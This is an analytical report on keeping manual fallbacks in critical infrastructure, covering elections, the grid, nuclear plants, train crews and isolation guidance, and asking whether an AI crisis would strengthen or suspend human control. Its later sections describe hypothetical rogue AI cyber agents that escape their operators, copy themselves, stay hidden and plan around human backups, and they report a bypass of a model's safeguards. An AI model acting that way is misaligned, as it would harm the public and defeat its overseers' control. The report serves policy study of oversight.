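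Russian interference in the 2016 election, which included attempts to break into state election systems, made that weakness much harder to ignore, though investigators found no evidence that anyone had changed votes. In January 2017 the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure, which gave states easier access to federal security help but did not require them to use paper. Virginia withdrew its last paperless machines that September, two months before an election, and in 2019 a federal judge barred Georgia from using its paperless machines after that year. Congress added $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million for 2020.

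Christopher Krebs, who ran CISA during the 2020 election, put the share of votes with a paper record at 82% in 2016 and 95% in 2020. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, estimated about 98% for 2024. Most votes already had a paper record before the crisis because many states had turned against paperless machines in the previous decade. The interference seems to have sped up a change that computer scientists had long been asking for.

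Elections gained a manual fallback, but scanners still count most of the ballots. In November 2020, Georgia's officials counted about five million presidential votes by hand to check a margin of roughly 12,000. They could not have done this with the machines they had used two years earlier.

Some states also require people to check a sample of ballots after every election. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017. In this kind of audit, officials draw ballots at random, read them by eye and stop once they have strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. If the margin is m, written as a share of the votes, one common method needs an average of about

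6 / m²

ballots in a two-candidate race when the reported count is right. The 6 comes from allowing at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong winner. A margin of 10 percentage points needs about 600 ballots and a margin of one point about 60,000, almost regardless of how many people voted. Sampling makes this required human step cheap unless the race is close, which probably makes it easier to keep.

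Paper ballots have lasted partly because voters fill them in and poll workers handle them at every election, so a county does not need a separate budget to keep people in practice. Federal attention to elections has been less durable. According to AFCEA's *CISA To Reinstate 329 Positions*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, indicated in May 2026 that the agency still regards elections as critical infrastructure, but its new programme for protecting such infrastructure had no specific measures for them, even with midterms due that November.

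### The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act

Senators Angus King of Maine and Jim Risch of Idaho noticed that Ukrainian crews had restored power by hand in 2015 and wrote a bill to test similar backups for the American grid, an approach they called "retro", according to PubKGroup. An early version set aside $10 million for a pilot programme and $1.5 million for a ten-member working group to assess the results.

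The version of the bill the Senate passed in June 2019 included research into "analog and nondigital control systems", and Utility Dive described it as a study of replacing automated systems with low-tech redundancies. Such systems can still be automatic. A float switch wired directly to a pump starts it without anyone's help and contains no program for an attacker to change. The bill's supporters were also interested in human-operated controls, but simpler automation could meet part of the same need.

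Congress passed the act that December as part of the annual defence bill. The Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)* describes the law's requirements, starting with a two-year pilot in the national laboratories. The pilot was to look for new kinds of weakness and evaluate technology and standards that could isolate and defend the most critical energy systems. A working group would then develop a national engineering strategy.

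The department formed a task force to do much of this work. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* describes it as a voluntary group from utilities, manufacturers, universities, laboratories and government. The group's documents include an engineering strategy and an interactive table of security standards. The strategy promotes cyber-informed engineering, which means considering cyberattacks when designing the physical system, so that a corrupted computer can do less harm. For example, an engineer might add a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure whatever the controller does.

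The Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) reports that an international standards body for automation and MITRE, which maintains a widely used list of software and hardware weaknesses, were adopting and expanding parts of this work. The department's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists the final report on how the department carried out the law as "coming soon".

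None of this required utilities to install hand-operated controls or keep crews who could use them. The act paid for research, which can influence designs for years without the yearly funding that drills need. That research may yet lead engineers to build equipment that is easier to run by hand. But the act did not provide crews to send to substations, which Ukraine's recovery depended on.

### Portable pumps and reactors that cool themselves

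On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all of its backup power. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling for days. Workers wired up car batteries to read their instruments and went into dark, radioactive buildings to open vents by hand, but three reactors melted down.

A year later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered American plants to prepare for the loss of all their normal and backup alternating-current power. The industry's answer, called FLEX, has three stages:

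1. Equipment already installed, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, keeps the fuel cool at first.
2. Staff bring out portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables from storage on the site and connect them by hand.
3. Heavier equipment arrives from depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which can supply any American plant within 24 hours.

The installed equipment gives people several hours to do the rest. The nuclear industry estimated that it had spent more than $4 billion on its response to Fukushima, or about $40 million per reactor. Plant owners probably would not have paid to maintain pumps for an event that might never happen if the order had left the choice to them.

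In 2019 the NRC turned the order into a permanent regulation, which requires plants to maintain the equipment and train the people who would use it. The commissioners dropped the proposed requirement for periodic drills. Plants can still hold them, but the change shows that a regulator can make a fallback permanent while requiring less practice than it first proposed.

Newer reactors, by contrast, depend less on operators. The Westinghouse AP1000, two of which began operating at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, is designed to cool itself for 72 hours after an accident with no operator action and no AC power. Water flows down from tanks above the reactor, and natural circulation carries the heat away. After three days, people have to start refilling the water supply. Unlike a control system that constantly makes decisions, this kind of automation relies on gravity, which cannot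 be hacked, although some valves have to open before the water can flow.

The NRC had certified an earlier version of this design in 2006, before the Fukushima accident made the idea more attractive. Owners of older reactors could not afford to rebuild them around tanks and gravity, so they bought portable equipment for workers to connect. Designers of new reactors could remove the need for people to act in the first three days. The same emergency can therefore strengthen manual fallback in old plants and reduce the need for it in new ones. The NRC's rule also applies to new reactors, so the staff at Vogtle must still prepare for what happens after the tanks run low.

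### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, as technology took over some of the work. The locomotive engineer drives, while the conductor is in charge of the crew, speaks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems and other surprises. In recent years more railways have begun running trains with one person.

In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) describes how the American regulator took almost eleven years to get from that accident to a working rule:

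- In August 2013 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety. The committee's working group could not agree.
- In 2016 the FRA proposed a two-person minimum.
- In 2019 it withdrew the proposal, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and tried to override state laws on crew size.
- In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the withdrawal.
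- In April 2024 the FRA issued a new rule, which took effect that June.

Eight railways and trade groups challenged the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one.

The rule normally requires two people aboard a covered train. This is a required human step, although the rule demands the second person's presence more than any particular action. But small and medium-sized railways can start one-person operations by notifying the FRA if the train carries no hazardous materials, and those that had already run such operations for two years can continue them even with hazardous cargo. The largest railways must submit a risk assessment and persuade the FRA that one person would be at least as safe as two. Remote-controlled trains are exempt.

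A small railway that uses the notice route must fit the locomotive with an alerter, which sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing for too long. The alerter can detect an unresponsive engineer, but it cannot inspect the train for a broken coupling.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* opposes the rule, arguing that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data support a minimum of two. The FRA itself concluded something close to this in 2019. Supporters can point to an oil-train fire at Casselton, North Dakota, in December 2013, where a crew of several people kept the situation from getting much worse. One accident on each side is weak evidence, and automatic braking has since taken over some of the monitoring that a second crew member provided. The court did not settle the question,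 because it had only to decide whether the FRA had acted reasonably within its powers, and it gave the agency considerable latitude.

The railways also objected to the cost of a second crew member on trains they would otherwise have run with one person. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court discounted the predicted cost partly because the FRA might approve some one-person crews. A required human step is probably easier to keep than to bring back. For most railways the rule preserves a job they were already paying for, whereas restoring the five-person crews of the 1960s would have required them to hire thousands of people.

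It still needs political support. The first Trump administration withdrew the proposal. The second defended the finished rule in court, and the engineers' union BLET gave it "full credit" for doing so. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments on the new proposal supported it. Train crews have large unions and a visible job to defend, while a utility's unused fallback has neither.

### CI Fortify

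CI Fortify (short for critical infrastructure) is the most ambitious attempt to prepare infrastructure to run without outside networks. Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, launched it in October 2025, and CISA adopted a version for the United States on May 5, 2026. Under the plan, operators would learn to run their most important operational technology in isolation.

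The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) set a target of operating in isolation for three months and being able to rebuild the isolated systems completely. CISA's version asks operators to plan for "weeks to months" of isolation, according to CyberScoop's *CISA wants critical infrastructure to operate ‘weeks to months’ in isolation*. CISA also tells them to assume that phone and internet links are unreliable and that attackers already have some access to the control network.

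Australia's three-month figure is deliberately long. ASD's Heidi Hutchison told iTnews, in *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, that a company might cope for a week or two without a link to its billing system, but not for three months without planning for it.

Before deciding what to isolate, an operator identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and works out how much service they need. A power company can prioritise some customers by choosing which lines to energise. A water utility has less choice, as CISA's Andersen pointed out, because its network isn't designed to prioritise particular customers.

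CISA, ASD and their partners published detailed joint advice on July 28, 2026, a day after controls began failing in Minnesota and New Jersey. The timing was a coincidence, since ASD had spent twelve months consulting the industry. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gives an invented electricity transmission company as an example. As the threat grows, the company would:

1. stop remote workers from reaching the control systems
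2. stop staff from reaching them remotely from within the company's own premises
3. cut all links between the control systems and other company networks
4. cut the less important links to other control systems, including those of neighbouring utilities
5. isolate the control systems completely.

The company should decide in advance what will trigger each step. The guidance also advises operators to keep a printed copy of the plan and to test isolation on all their vital systems together, because a partial test can miss something those systems share. A control network might depend on an office server to log staff in or set its clocks, and nobody may notice until the connection is gone.

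Isolation has its own drawbacks. It "will trigger manual processes", according to the guidance, and it interrupts the automatic exchange of data with other utilities. Isolated computers also miss security updates. Staff have to carry files in on memory sticks or other removable media, which can introduce malware.

Disconnecting a network does not remove an intruder already inside it. Duncan Greatwood, whose company Xage Security sells products for controlling access within networks, made this objection in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. He has a commercial interest, but the 2016 attack on Kyiv supports his point, because the malware needed no outside connection. The second half of the CI Fortify programme addresses this problem by having operators keep clean backups, practise replacing systems and switch to manual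 operation if isolation fails.

### What keeps running in isolation

An isolated plant may still be highly automated. A self-contained PLC, like the one in the town with one well, would keep filling the tank. In its original guidance, ASD expects manual work mainly where an automated process crosses the isolated network's boundary. The operator might have to order chlorine by phone or copy meter readings into the billing system, but would not have to start and stop the pump.

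Isolation is very different from what Childersburg did in July 2026, when its staff switched SCADA off and ran the water system by hand. An operator who isolates before anyone has tampered with the controllers may not have to run the pumps manually. Preparing for isolation can also add equipment. Operators who follow the joint guidance build local capabilities inside the control network, so a plant that relied on the office's clock and login servers would need its own.

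Operators with many distant sites have a harder time. In the earlier example, one person with remote readings looked after 30 sites in a 40-hour week. If isolation stopped the readings and every site again needed a visit each weekday, the visits would take 100 hours a week. Over 13 weeks, the utility would need 780 extra hours of work for routine visits alone.

According to the guidance, physical isolation may not be feasible for such operators. It suggests dedicated fibre where they can get it and strong encryption where they have to use a phone company's network. Both measures protect remote control without replacing it with manual control.

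### Who has to do it, and who pays

CI Fortify is voluntary in both countries. In Australia, ASD is not a regulator, and Hutchison told iTnews that the Department of Home Affairs would decide what, if anything, becomes mandatory. In the United States, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, also describes the programme as not binding.

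Operators pay for most of these changes. Hutchison acknowledged that operators would have to invest in understanding what they need and perhaps in rebuilding their networks. ASD hopes they will include this in their existing multi-year spending plans. Such plans would suit the purchase of new switches and cables better than the yearly cost of keeping people trained.

After the July attacks, state and federal lawmakers proposed new money for protecting infrastructure (Teale, 2026, *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*). The White House also started Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot to stress-test water utilities in Texas, which could become a national model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas*).

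In August 2026, after losing about a third of its staff, CISA told its regional advisers to stop doing six types of free assessment, Cybersecurity Dive found. One of them examined whether an organisation could keep its service running during a crisis. CISA said it was removing redundant questionnaires and would direct operators to another set of security goals. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that anyone else could offer these operators a similar service at a price they could afford. CISA is hiring again and had made at least 250 tentative job offers by September, according to MeriTalk.

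Evidence that operators have adopted CI Fortify is thin. In May, Andersen said CISA had begun its first couple of assessments under the programme and had no target for the total. He declined to name the participants. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* encourages water utilities to use the advice for planning. This shows that the advice has reached the industry, but not that any utility has disconnected its systems and operated that way for a month. JP Castellanos, an analyst at a security company, expects a significant gap for utilities that use cloud-connected control systems. In *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift*, Castellanos adds that most utilities think they are more isolated than they are.

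A 2025 survey reported by the SANS Institute gives some idea of the starting point before the American launch. Only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats. Organisations that included field technicians and operators in their exercises reported readiness levels 1.7 times higher. However, respondents were judging their own readiness, and well-run organisations may be more likely to invite technicians.

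The same survey offers some support for binding rules. The SANS Institute reports that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also be larger and richer, which could explain part of the difference.

A voluntary programme can put some pressure on operators without a new law. Crowell & Moring expect regulators, insurers and courts to ask, after a serious incident, whether an operator had followed CI Fortify. In the invented town, if a utility bore half of the loss, the fallback paid for itself only when the yearly chance of failure was at least 5.6%. If lawsuits made the utility bear the whole loss, that threshold would fall to 2.8%. This pressure would work better on a large power company than on a small town's water department, which may lack both the money to prepare and enough assets to be worth suing.

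## Would an AI or cyber crisis strengthen human control or suspend it?

The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the agencies behind CI Fortify, lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable in *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*. A crisis involving AI could lead utilities and governments to keep more people able to overrule the machines. It could also lead them to suspend human control by letting machines complete steps that used to require a person. Both outcomes are plausible, though mostly for different jobs.

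### The case for strengthening human control

The case has three premises:

1. An AI or cyberattack does its damage through control systems.
2. A distant attacker can corrupt a machine more easily than a person standing beside it.
3. Authorities already advise utilities to keep a manual capability.

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) develop the first premise by describing software that could plan and carry out a whole cyber operation without a person. They found that AI tools available at the time could handle nearly every stage of an attack on their own, but not the last, in which the attacker chooses what to disrupt and when. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. AI models have since become much better at cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable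 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

Dubber and Lazar expect governments to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening to disrupt civilian life gives a government leverage. A cyber agent that escapes its operators could keep running by copying itself onto other computers, whereas an escaped armed drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. They acknowledge that an agent spread across distant machines would run slowly. It could stop a pump only through equipment that obeys electronic commands, so a hand switch would help.

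However, an attacker can stop a service without accessing its controls. Colonial shut down its pipeline after ransomware reached its office computers, and Norsk Hydro's extrusion plants lost output because workers could not see customer orders. Adding manual operators would have done little to solve either problem.

The second premise is true in a simple sense, since an intruder can send one command to a hundred PLCs but would have to deceive a hundred workers separately. But an attacker can plan around those workers. In Dubber and Lazar's invented example, an agent with orders to disrupt an election reads the electoral commission's internal documents and learns that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote, so it wipes the servers and their backups eight days before.

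Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, similarly told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that AI could help attackers turn off the lights and disable the backup systems. The risk depends on the kind of backup. An attacker can strike before staff make a last-minute printout, but would find a permanently installed hand switch harder to disable. The crew using the switch still need trustworthy instructions, because a forged phone call could send them to the wrong substation.

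### What the agencies advise about AI in control rooms

The most relevant guidance on the third premise is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with seven other agencies from the United States and five allied countries. Published in December 2025, it warns against letting large language models make safety decisions and gives people different roles depending on what the AI does.

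When AI only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, operators can put its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are more cautious about AI that changes the controls itself, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved, and using safety thresholds or separate sensors to trigger human intervention.

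How much work human approval creates depends on the threshold for requiring it. Suppose an AI at a treatment plant proposes 200 changes a day and an operator needs two minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a shift. If only the largest 5% need approval, the operator spends 20 minutes on ten changes, but the AI makes the other 190 without anyone checking them first.

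The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. They suggest training people to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. They want every process that uses AI to have a way back to "traditional automation or manual". A utility could therefore follow the advice by switching off the AI and letting a PLC run the pump by fixed rules, without anyone operating it by hand.

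Because the advice is voluntary, it is a limited guide to what utilities will do. Dubber and Lazar want utilities to keep manual overrides, paper copies of critical records and local controls that people can operate, though they say they are not calling for a wholesale return to manual operation. They note that much of this advice is old and that many operators have not followed it, either because of the cost or because they trusted their digital defences. A crisis might weaken that trust but would not reduce the cost.

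### The case for suspending human control

The opposite case has four premises:

1. Attacks happen faster than people can respond.
2. Defenders need AI to keep up.
3. Utilities do not have enough staff.
4. War or rivalry makes human steps look too costly.

The first premise is weak when the harm takes much longer than the break-in. An AI agent may get into a controller in minutes, but a tank with 20 hours of water still takes 20 hours to empty. The premise is much stronger for computer networks and for a power grid that can collapse in half a minute.

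Some evidence supports the second premise. In June 2026 the US government partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that the first users to regain access were American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". But defenders who have a capable model do not have to let it act alone, and some of the most useful defences, such as taking exposed controllers off the internet, do not need AI.

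The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* notes that small utilities have few people who understand cybersecurity. A utility that cannot spare someone to secure a modem may also struggle to install and supervise an AI system. In July 2026, these short-staffed utilities were the ones that switched to manual operation. Staff shortages are therefore a better reason to fund automation in the next budget than to adopt it during an attack.

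The fourth premise gets some support from US policy. A national security directive of June 5, 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government that wants fewer limits on AI might also want fewer human approvals, but it could reject a company's restrictions and still require a person to act. Dubber and Lazar describe a more direct risk. A small country without nuclear weapons might build a cyber agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership, because a threat that doesn't depend on surviving leaders is harder to stop.

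### Human control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons policy suggests that rivalry won't necessarily eliminate human steps. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, endorsed the principle that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed building on that principle for other military uses of AI, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

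Governments have been less willing to bind themselves. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight". *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained. A government may object to other wording or to outside demands about its arsenal, so these votes do not prove that any of these states wants a machine to launch its weapons.

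Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that governments have found it fairly easy to say they won't let AI launch nuclear weapons but have made no formal commitments. Nuclear cooperation is weak in general, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor.

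A person can also keep the final decision but lose much of the ability to make it well. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI could shorten the time for judgement and give commanders a menu of software-generated options. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. The essay proposes talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading toward nuclear escalation, while only a person could authorise an attack.

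The nuclear case shows that rivals can endorse human control even when time is short and the stakes are extreme. But it applies poorly to utilities. Leaders hope never to make a launch decision, so keeping a person in charge adds almost no work on an ordinary day. Approving the 200 daily changes at the treatment plant could take up most of someone's job.

### What players chose in RAND's exercise

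The American research organisation RAND has tested how officials and analysts might respond if AI attacked infrastructure. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior advisers to the US president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

In the first half of each session, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

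In all four sessions, players wanted to shut down infected machines and cut infrastructure off from the attack. They doubted the government could do it, and they wanted a list of what to unplug first. Some suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, because a software switch might not work on a compromised machine. They also wanted backups for critical systems. RAND's analysts thought the players' requests might imply manual backups, but they don't report that any player asked for them. In every session, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against such attacks.

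The players' preference for shutting systems down is unsurprising because the scenario itself raised that option. They were also advising a president and did not have to keep the water supply running afterwards. Turning off a water controller restores human control only if someone can run the pumps, and the exercise did not test whether anyone could.

The players' first choice also depended on who they thought was attacking. They favoured preparing for a wider conflict if it was China, but wanted to work with China to lock down networks if it was a rogue AI. This suggests a government could hesitate over its response in the first hours even if it had the means to disconnect everything.

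### The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government restricted AI in response to an alarm in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on June 9. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

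The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with an extra safeguard. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no unusual danger because weaker models could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in that conclusion, though it says the government's testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

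According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the order concerned access by non-US nationals. The government did not publish it at the time. It did not settle what AI may control in a power station or water plant. The models had been available for three days, too little time for a utility to rebuild its operations around them, and users could turn to older models. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce Department official later told Congress the order had not gone through an interagency review. It may therefore be a poor guide to how the government would decide on a longer and more serious restriction.

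The episode is better evidence about dependence, because foreign cyber defenders lost a tool with almost no notice, for a reason unrelated to their own actions. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only days before the order took it away.

### Five possible crises

The table gives the most likely direction in five crises, based on evidence from earlier emergencies. Some of these predictions could easily be wrong.

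| Crisis | What it takes away | Over hours | Over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks many utilities | Trustworthy control, perhaps backups too | Manual operation and isolation | Mostly better-protected automation |
| A control-room AI misbehaves | Trust in one program | Older automatic controls | Human approval of the AI's larger changes |
| An AI service disappears | A tool that staff rely on | Other software and more human analysis | A second supplier or a local model |
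| Cyberattack during a war | Control, staff, parts and communications | More hand operation, but fewer approvals in network defence | Uncertain |
| Pandemic when capable robots exist | Workers | Remote work and any robots already on site | More automation |

An AI-run attack could resemble July 2026 on a much larger scale. Suppose a state has ten specialist teams and each needs two days to clean up one utility. They could clean up 30 utilities in six days, but 300 would take 60. The last utilities would have to operate by hand for about two months, and many would run out of rested staff long before then. Legislators might require manual fallback after a long emergency, as the US nuclear regulator did after the Fukushima accident. After a short emergency, utilities would probably buy firewalls and keep the same number of operators.

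Past cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Sulmeyer explains in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack* that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts. AI could make up for the missing experts but may help less with prediction, because two water plants with the same controllers can have different pipes and tanks. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, told Axios that a country might also cause an outage unintentionally if it lost control of an AI agent inside another country's water or food systems.

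The government might also be slow to coordinate a recovery on this scale. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that CISA has no clear power to direct other government bodies in a crisis.

An AI failure in the control room would cause less manual work than a cyberattack. Suppose the town with one well used AI to pump when electricity was cheap, and the AI let the tank run too low. The operator could switch off the AI, and the PLC would go back to its fixed start and stop levels. But if the utility had removed those levels when it installed the AI, the operator would have to run the pump by hand. Of the five crises, this one may be the most likely to lead to a rule requiring a human check. A regulator could identify the decision that a person should have checked, whereas much of the blame for an outside attack falls on the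 attacker. The rule would also burden only utilities that use such AI.

If an AI service disappeared, the controllers could still be trusted, so crews would not need to operate valves by hand. Office staff would have to forecast demand or rank repairs without the tool, which would be hardest at a utility that had laid off staff after buying the service. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to ask vendors whether their AI can work on site without a constant internet connection. The lasting change would therefore probably be that operators arrange another source of AI and treat human skills as a secondary precaution.

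CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on July 21, 2026, in which members of two US House committees played the American side against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began with a crisis over Taiwan in the summer of 2027. In a real crisis of this kind, crews might close breakers by hand while officials let defensive software act without approval. A government might also waive a rule such as the two-person train crew requirement to keep freight moving, though this is speculation. It is hard to predict whether the lasting shift would be toward automation or manual control, because Ukraine, the best real wartime example, kept its manual skills while modernising its grid.

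A pandemic would favour automation most clearly if robots could do the repairs, sampling and site visits that still need people. In the earlier example, people cost the town $180,000 in an ordinary year and $260,000 in a pandemic year. The town would have reason to buy a robot that replaced them for less than $180,000 a year even without a pandemic, so the pandemic would change the decision only if the robot cost between $180,000 and $260,000. A robot rented by the month would be especially attractive, since the town would not have to pay for ten years of use to get through one bad year. The town could also return it afterwards, which would weaken the lock-in.

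Capable robots would also weaken the protection that a hand-operated valve provides. At present, nobody can open or close the valve without a person there to turn it. Once a robot can turn it, a person will be involved only if a rule or the owner requires it, and an attacker who took over the robot could turn the valve too.

### People at the valves, machines on the network

A crisis could strengthen human control at the pumps while reducing it in network defence. Dubber and Lazar recommend both local human control of equipment and machine learning that can spot intruders in real time. The recommendations are compatible because the two jobs have very different workloads.

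Suppose a security analyst needs three minutes to approve each connection that software wants to block. The analyst can handle 20 requests an hour, which is enough for a normal day's 15 an hour. If an attack raises the number to 100 an hour, 240 requests are waiting after three hours, and the newest will wait another 12 hours. A manager can find more analysts, let people approve requests without reading them, or let the software block connections without approval. The third option is the cheapest, and it suspends human approval. The attack does not, however, require the people operating a water tank to make decisions any faster.

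Manual fallback may even encourage utilities to automate their cyber defence. A town with two days of water in its tower and a crew on call to run the pumps by hand can let software cut a suspicious connection at 3 a.m. without waiting for a person to approve it, because a false alarm costs only some overtime.

### A compromise that nobody notices

Operators return to manual control only if they know something is wrong. A lockout like those of July 2026 reveals the attack, but a more careful attacker would leave the screens working. Dubber and Lazar expect that a rogue agent could be active only occasionally and stay hidden across many networks, so a utility could keep trusting its controls while the agent was inside them.

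Undetected access by intruders could also make automation look safer than it is. A manager who does not know that intruders have made a serious failure more likely will see no reason to pay for a fallback when the town most needs one.

Regular physical checks can uncover some of this deception. Suppose 3 of a utility's 30 sites are sending false readings, and each week an operator picks one site at random and compares its gauges with the screen. The operator has a 10% chance of finding a false reading in any given week and about a 65% chance of finding at least one within ten weeks. These checks will not catch an intruder who has not yet changed anything. But they can allow staff to return to manual control before the tank runs dry, and they give staff a reason to visit equipment that otherwise seems to run itself.

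### Whether a hostile AI would gain from a shortage of workers

Dubber and Lazar do not discuss labour shortages, but their argument that people at the equipment can limit the damage suggests that a hostile AI would benefit from a shortage.

In the earlier example of 50 sites, a pandemic that cut five crews to three would give an attacker 14 more hours before the last site was back under human control. If owners then automated and did not replace the workers who left, that advantage could last for years. An AI could benefit from the shortage without causing or wanting it.

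A severe shortage of workers could also harm the AI. Dubber and Lazar point out that software, unlike physical weapons, needs no fuel or maintenance of its own. But the computers it runs on need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people keep the power stations and data centres working. Although a short absence of these people would probably help a hostile AI, a long and widespread one could deprive it of the machines it depends on and be as dangerous to it as to everyone else.

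A hostile AI would depend less on human workers if it controlled robots that could repair power lines and replace failed servers. It would still need factories to make the parts, and those factories need workers and power too.

Human attackers, like AI attackers, benefit when staff are absent. A utility that keeps enough people on call to cover a pandemic would give both less time to act, so it can prepare without first determining what goals an AI might have.
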